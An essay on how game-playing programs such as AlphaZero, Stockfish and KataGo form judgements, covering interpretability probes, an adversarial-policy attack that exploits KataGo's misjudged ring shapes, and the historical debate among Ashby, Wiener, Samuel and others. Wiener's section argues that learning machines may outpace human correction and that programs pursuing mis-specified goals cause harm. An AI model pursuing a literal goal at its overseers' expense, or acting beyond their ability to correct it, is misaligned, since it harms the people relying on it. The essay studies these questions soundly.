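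The researchers also trained a probe to recover Stockfish 8's total score from AlphaZero's network. In 12 outliers, the probe's score favoured White much more than Stockfish's did, and in all of them White could take Black's queen. The two programs seem to divide the work between evaluation and search differently. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out a capture like this because its search will play it out, while AlphaZero's network apparently includes part of the result in its evaluation.

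A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, because the probe may be relying on something correlated with it. A player with an extra queen usually has more legal moves, for example, so a probe for mobility could do fairly well from numbers that only describe the queens. Even when the network represents a concept, later layers may not use it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Researchers can test whether a concept is used by changing the internal numbers and checking whether the move changes, as Sandmann and colleagues did with safety, or by testing the program's behaviour directly. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combined probes with behavioural tests for a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex.

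### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only look for ideas that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that people might not have. They looked for directions in the network's internal numbers that corresponded to plans in its search. They kept a direction if it contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another program could learn to play better from examples of it. In a separate test with known strategic themes, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a theme when its internal numbers were pushed in that theme's direction. This is evidence that the network uses what the direction represents, which a probe can't show.

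Four grandmasters then took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They next studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The study reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
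|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one of the first puzzles, one grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advance weakened Black's king so much that in one line White could safely trade the queen for a bishop and a knight.

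All four grandmasters improved, but one gained only a single puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the first ones. Nobody in the study practised without AlphaZero's calculations, so the effect of practice alone is unknown. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero but not necessarily at winning games. AlphaZero chose its moves in the puzzles using its network and search together, so what the players learned may have come partly from search.

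### A shape that Go programs misjudge

In Go, players capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. This opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

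More search made the attack harder, but the trained opponent could still win when KataGo searched 10 million positions a move. KataGo scores the positions in its search with the same network that misjudges the ring, so searching more of them mostly repeats the mistake. In the rook endgame that Sadikov and colleagues studied, errors of similar size largely cancelled out when the program compared moves, but KataGo's error affects one kind of position, and the opponent steers the game towards it. Leela's lost puzzle solutions are easier to recover, because a moderate search soon reaches a mate or a gain of material that its network scores correctly.

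KataGo's developer responded by adding games with such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and others, and found that newly trained opponents could overcome all of them. One won 65 per cent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network, which used 4,096 visits a move. After the developer added examples of that attack to the training data, another new opponent still won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network, even though KataGo used 65,536 visits a move. The original attack had done better against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training probably reduced the weakness. But the weakness remained as of 2024, although the researchers describe the positions as easy for a person to play correctly.

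## Arguments over whose judgement it is

KataGo's preference for treating a ring of stones around a small group as safe came from training. Nobody programmed it in, although people chose the network, the training method and the goal. People were already arguing in the 1950s, before any program played chess or checkers well, over whether such preferences belong to the machine or to its makers, and they often meant different things by the question.

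### Ashby and Bigelow on better criteria

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) lists two discussions of chess machines by Ashby in 1952, one at the ninth Macy conference on cybernetics and one in a journal article titled "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?"

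At the conference Ashby set aside machines that win by calculation. A designer who sees three moves ahead can build a machine that sees four, and it's no great puzzle if the machine wins. Ashby was interested in positions that the machine can't work out to the end, where it needs some criterion for preferring one to another. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If the designer writes the criterion, it can be no better than the designer's own judgement.
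2. Random variation can produce criteria that the designer has never thought of.
3. The results of games can pick out the better ones, even if the designer has no idea why they are better.
4. A machine can therefore end up with better criteria than its designer could give it.

Shannon had suggested much the same thing two years earlier. A higher-level program would make small changes to the terms and weights of the evaluation function and keep the values that won the most games. Shannon thought the methods proposed so far were not very practical.

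At the conference, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information, so it couldn't be the source of the improvement. He also argued that Ashby could not separate strategy from analysis in the way his own question required.

A small calculation supports the first objection. Suppose a program generates 1,024 random sets of weights, one of which is the best. Identifying it takes ten bits of information, or ten yes-or-no answers, which have to come from games because nothing in the list indicates which set is best. A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so it supplies at most 1.6 bits, and usually far less, because luck strongly affects games between similar programs. Stockfish's developers need about 100,000 games to measure a difference to within one Elo point.

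Ashby himself later made nearly the same point in *What is an intelligent machine?*, a 1961 paper, where he argued that neither people nor machines can choose better than chance unless they take in and process information. A random source could still supply candidates. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* quotes Ashby's remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* describes a design with two separate systems, one of which generates the alternatives. Success then depends on telling good candidates from bad ones, which *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, a recent essay, presents as Ashby's crucial insight.

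The answer also depends on how long the selection takes. Suppose a criterion consists of 20 yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. A program that can only test all 20 together will need about 524,000 attempts on average. If it can test each choice separately, 20 tests are enough. Ashby noted in 1961 that knowing intermediate goals can cut search time "fabulously", according to *Chess*, an index to his notebooks. But someone has to supply those goals. Samuel supplied them by fixing the value of extra pieces, whereas AlphaZero was given no such goals and needed thousands of processors to play its training games.

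Pollack and Blair's backgammon program is the closest thing to a test of Ashby's recipe. It became competitive just by keeping small changes that helped, so variation and selection can work in a real game. Michie's matchboxes show how selection can go wrong, since a single blunder by the opponent made a losing move the machine's most likely choice. The experiments with random leaf scores fit Bigelow's objection, because the preference for mobility came from the rules and the search, not from the random numbers.

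Bigelow's other objection seems to me the deeper one.

The rules of chess fix the value of every position, as backward induction shows, so a better criterion is a shortcut for a calculation that nobody has done. Nim has a perfect shortcut, and chess networks learn a partial one from search scores. Even a program that never looks ahead does a lot of arithmetic. The chess transformer has 270 million parameters, so a person doing one multiplication per parameter, at one a second, would need more than eight years to score a single move. Ashby wanted to exclude machines that win by brute calculation, but that would also exclude every strong evaluation network.

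His conclusion holds even without the exclusion. TD-Gammon tended to split its back pieces, which was better than the advice experts had followed for thirty years. Tesauro could not have written this into the program, because hardly anyone believed that splitting was better.

### Wiener's objection to the perfect opponent

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, put tic-tac-toe on one side of a line and chess and checkers on the other. Tic-tac-toe has a complete theory. In the larger games, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued, machines play much as expert but limited people do, by evaluations that are incomplete. He also thought that minimax was the wrong ideal for such games:

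1. Nobody can work out the best move against the best reply, and so on to the end, in a game as complicated as checkers.
2. The actual opponent is limited too, and past games are evidence of those limits.
3. A player should therefore choose moves against this opponent and not against an imaginary perfect one.

Wiener's example was Admiral Nelson, whose boldness depended on a realistic view of how inexperienced the continental navies were. If Nelson had assumed that his enemies would use the best possible strategy, he would have committed himself to a long and perhaps losing struggle.

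The standard reply is that a minimax player gets at least the guaranteed result against anyone. The tic-tac-toe position with three free squares shows what a player can give up for that guarantee. X can block on square 1, which forces O to block the left column, or set a trap on square 4, which loses unless O overlooks the diagonal. The averages count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

| Opponent | Fails to block the column | Overlooks the diagonal | X's average after square 1 | X's average after square 4 |
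|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0 | −1 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | +0.5 | 0 |
| Weak on diagonals | 10% | 90% | +0.1 | +0.8 |

Wiener is right about the last opponent. But the trap is worse against a random player, so X has to know which mistakes O makes, not just that O makes some. If X is wrong about this and O plays perfectly, X will lose every game.

The attacks on KataGo are probably the best evidence for Wiener's view. They exploited a habit of one particular opponent, as Friedel did by hand with a chess computer's horizon effect. AlphaZero and Stockfish, however, reached their strength without studying any opponent's record, and a program far stronger than its opponents can overrate them and still win.

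Wiener then described levels of judgement in chess. Strategy sits above tactics, the considerations that went into the strategy sit above that, and the question of how much of the past still counts sits above those. A chess theorist may decide, for instance, that a fashionable opening has lost its value and that it is time to revive an older one. Each level requires studying a longer record than the one below. Wiener compared the levels to Bertrand Russell's logical types (classes, classes of classes and so on) and thought it futile to look for a policy that was best at all of them at once.

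Wiener expected that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain was better than the machine, though that level might keep rising. His idea of levels is a useful way to describe the designer's part in game-playing programs. Each time a program took over one level of judgement, people still had choices to make at the next. Shannon chose the weights himself, while Samuel chose a rule for changing them and had to decide how many recent cases the rule should average over. Stockfish's developers now decide which positions, scored by which other program, their network should learn from.

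### Wiener and Samuel on control

Wiener's main target was a common assumption: that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in, and that it therefore always remains under their control. He argued against it as follows:

1. A learning machine changes its own weighting of the factors it considers, on the basis of past games.
2. It can then beat its programmer with tactics and weightings that the programmer did not foresee.
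3. People may take much longer to understand its choices than it takes to make them.
4. The programmer may therefore be unable to correct it in time, even if a full explanation is possible later.

Samuel replied in the journal Science four months afterwards. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of the reply, which amounts to this:

1. A machine has no will, and does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
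2. Its apparent intentions are those the programmer specified, or subsidiary ones that it derives by the programmer's rules.
3. Apart from the occasional malfunction, therefore, "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

Samuel wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

Wiener and Samuel agreed that checkers programs could learn to outplay their programmers. Wiener said this could happen after 10 to 20 hours, and Samuel had reported in 1959 that eight or ten hours could be enough. Wiener also allowed that people might, in principle, be able to understand the elements of any machine's behaviour sooner or later, but he worried about the delay. His argument doesn't require the machine to have a will, so denying that it has one doesn't refute the argument.

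Samuel's conclusion is also ambiguous. If he only meant that the inputs determine the output, he was right, however surprising the output may be. Böck gave a computer the rules of Connect Four, and it worked out that the first player can win on ply 41. The rules determined that answer, but Böck didn't write it in from his own knowledge. If Samuel meant that a program can't produce a preference its makers lacked, the backgammon opening is a counterexample. Much of what goes into a learning program also doesn't come from its programmer. Samuel's own program used published games between experts, and Stockfish's network learns from evaluations by a program that other people wrote.

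The remark about subsidiary intentions holds up better. AlphaZero's designers gave it the goal of winning games, and it came to give weight to king safety because that helps to win them. This fits the idea that one intention is supplied from outside and many others follow from it.

Wiener's examples show why it isn't much comfort that a machine's judgement comes from its programmer. A bottle factory programmed for maximum production could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock. A machine trained on a war game could win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, if the rules for victory left those things out. Both machines do exactly what their programmers specified. A harmless version of this problem occurs in board games, where some programs wander from one won position to another because nobody programmed them to finish. Samuel and Wiener could agree that the fault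 in such cases came from the programmer.

The evidence from games is mixed on whether people lose control. Someone checking one position a second would need over six years to go through one second of Deep Blue's search, so nobody could have supervised it move by move. But its team could and did change the weights between games. KataGo's developer had much more time and still hadn't removed the weakness in 2024, so speed isn't the only obstacle to correcting a program.

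Wiener also compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Chess programs don't support this. Stockfish has become hundreds of Elo points stronger and its goal has not changed, though a program that can only make legal chess moves has few ways to disobey.

Wiener's position had changed. In 1952 he had written that the dangers of machines were not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". This is close to what Samuel later said against him. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) attributed Wiener's early confidence partly to a belief that computers would always be severely limited. He called the later worries almost paranoid and thought events had shown them to be largely unjustified. Samuel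 was judging how much harm computers had done by 1981, which doesn't answer the argument about time.

### Shannon's designer with pencil and paper

A remark Shannon made in 1950 supports both sides. He said that a program's designer can calculate the move it will choose in any position, and so "in a sense" can play just as well. In practice the calculation would take far too long, and Shannon thought the machine might well play better than its designer if both had equal time for a move.

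By his own figures, his machine would take 16 minutes to get through the billion positions in a three-move search. A designer who needed a minute for each position would evaluate 16 of them in that time, and would need about 1,900 years of continuous work to finish. In a real game, the designer would therefore do better to play chess in the ordinary way than to follow the program by hand.

Even in principle, the designer can predict the machine's moves only with enough information. If the machine chooses at random between nearly equal moves, the designer needs the random numbers. If the program learns, the designer also needs its current weights or a record of every game that shaped them.

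Anyone with a copy of the program and enough time, including the opponent, could work out its move. If being able to do so made the move the designer's judgement, it would also be the opponent's.

### Four different questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one: who wrote the criterion, who could predict the move, who could have judged as well without the machine, and who is responsible for the result. Two moves from the games and puzzles described earlier show how much the answers can differ.

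| Question | Deep Blue's pawn to f4 against Kasparov | AlphaZero's bishop to g5 in the grandmaster study |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criterion? | The team, which gave a value to pawn levers | Nobody wrote it, though designers set the goal |
| Who could predict the move? | Anyone with the design, the weights and enough time | Anyone with the network, the search settings and enough time |
| Who could have judged as well unaided? | Probably Benjamin, for this kind of move | Not the grandmaster who tried the puzzle |
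| Who answers for the result? | The people who built and entered the machine | The people who trained and used the program |

Samuel's position on authorship is right for every evaluation function that people wrote out as code. Shannon guessed that mobility was worth 0.1, and a program that gives up a pawn for mobility does so because of that guess. For learned evaluations, Ashby's position is stronger if the question is about the criterion rather than the goal. AlphaZero's designers chose the value of a draw but not that of a bishop.

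Even hand-written code can have a mixed origin. Stockfish's programmers proposed changes and used test games to choose which to keep. This is Ashby's method, with people instead of a random source generating the proposals.

Shannon is right about prediction, both in principle and in practice. Wiener's argument depends on the gap between principle and practice, while Samuel's needs only the principle. The gap does not depend on whether the program learns. A patient tic-tac-toe player could follow the complete search, but nobody could follow a deep search by hand in time, even if its evaluation only counted the pieces.

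Matches can help settle only one of the four questions, that of who could have judged as well, and the answer depends on the conditions. With unlimited time, a designer can always do as well as the program by imitating it. With equal time, Shannon's guess has proved correct many times. The most informative comparison holds the search fixed and changes only the criterion. In such a match, Maestro's evolved weights beat the hand-tuned ones, so training had found better judgement than the designers had supplied. However, the evolved weights imitated a program that other people had written, so the match shows only that Maestro outdid its own designers.

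Matches can't settle who is responsible for a result. Samuel's conclusion seems right, but his reasons are weaker than they look. If makers were responsible only for intentions they had specified, they could disown whatever they failed to foresee. A better reason is that people decide to build a program, choose its goal and let it act, and they can take the risk of surprises into account when they do. When Stockfish's maintainers deleted the old evaluation function, they didn't know every game the program would lose as a result, but they knew roughly how many points it would lose and accepted that. Wiener's factory owner is in a similar position, with more at stake.

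### Dreyfus: people don't play chess by calculating

Shannon predicted that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking, and many narrowed it. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, writes that computers got much better at the game, "but increasingly no one much cared". He describes how fast, deep minimax searches came to dominate computer chess while producing few theoretical insights.

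The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had begun to attack artificial intelligence in 1965, while the programs were still weak. The argument about chess in Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, rests on a distinction between counting out moves one by one and zeroing in on the part of the board that matters:

1. Strong players zero in on a promising area first, and only then count out particular moves.
2. Zeroing in depends on a sense of the whole position, which nobody can break down into explicit rules.
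3. A digital computer can only follow explicit rules, so it has to count out.
4. Computers therefore lack what makes a strong player strong, and counting will not take them far.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in a long polemic, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He objected that how chess feels to a person is no guide to how a machine must play it, and noted that people don't perceive the mosaic of their own retinas either. He also complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one method to show that a problem had no solution, and treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question. Papert answered that "some computers can play chess to some degree", and that any limit would have to be stated in terms of how well they played and how large the computers were. He added that a machine had easily beaten Dreyfus while one of Dreyfus's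 papers was still in press.

That game showed little about the best human players, but later results show more. Deep Blue won by counting out on a huge scale, which refutes the claim that counting out can't produce play at that level. The chess transformer reaches grandmaster level in online blitz without generating any replies, which refutes the claim that a computer must count out to play well. It runs on explicit rules for arithmetic, but nobody has written rules for it about which part of the board matters. In his third premise, Dreyfus wrongly treated those two kinds of rule as the same.

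The first premise has held up much better. De Groot's experiments support it, and selective programs could not compete until they were good at choosing which moves to ignore. Shannon also warned against copying people too closely, because computers are fast and accurate but weak at recognition. He therefore wanted them to calculate more than a person would, with a little selection added. The best programs worked largely this way for decades.

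Dreyfus's supporters could still point to the networks' weaknesses. The transformer plays much worse when the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, and KataGo loses positions that people find easy. These failures suggest that the networks' judgement of positions is narrower than a strong player's. But more counting would have avoided some of the failures, so they don't suggest that this judgement is merely counting.

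### Smith: reckoning is not judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, makes an argument that doesn't depend on how well machines play. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith calls what present systems do "reckoning" and keeps the word "judgment" for something more demanding:

1. Judgement requires a commitment to getting the world right, and responsibility for what one does as a result.
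2. A computer system of the present kind works with representations, but it doesn't care whether they are true or what follows from them.
3. However impressive its results, it is therefore reckoning and not judging.

One reply is that this changes the meaning of "judgement". A chess program's preference for mobility over a pawn is not the result of a completed calculation, and the rules don't settle it either, so plain reckoning doesn't fully describe the program. Smith could accept that and still say it isn't judgement in his sense. The disagreement is then partly about vocabulary, and using two words would be clearer.

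The rest of Smith's argument is about caring, and games are a poor test of that. The rules of chess define success completely, so a program can do everything the game requires without any concern for the world outside it. Stockfish checks its evaluations against deeper searches and lowers them when they keep turning out too high. This only slightly resembles taking responsibility for a mistake, because Stockfish is comparing one calculation with another and would do so in the same way if nobody ever looked at the result. A higher or lower rating wouldn't change that, so ratings can't count for or against Smith's argument.
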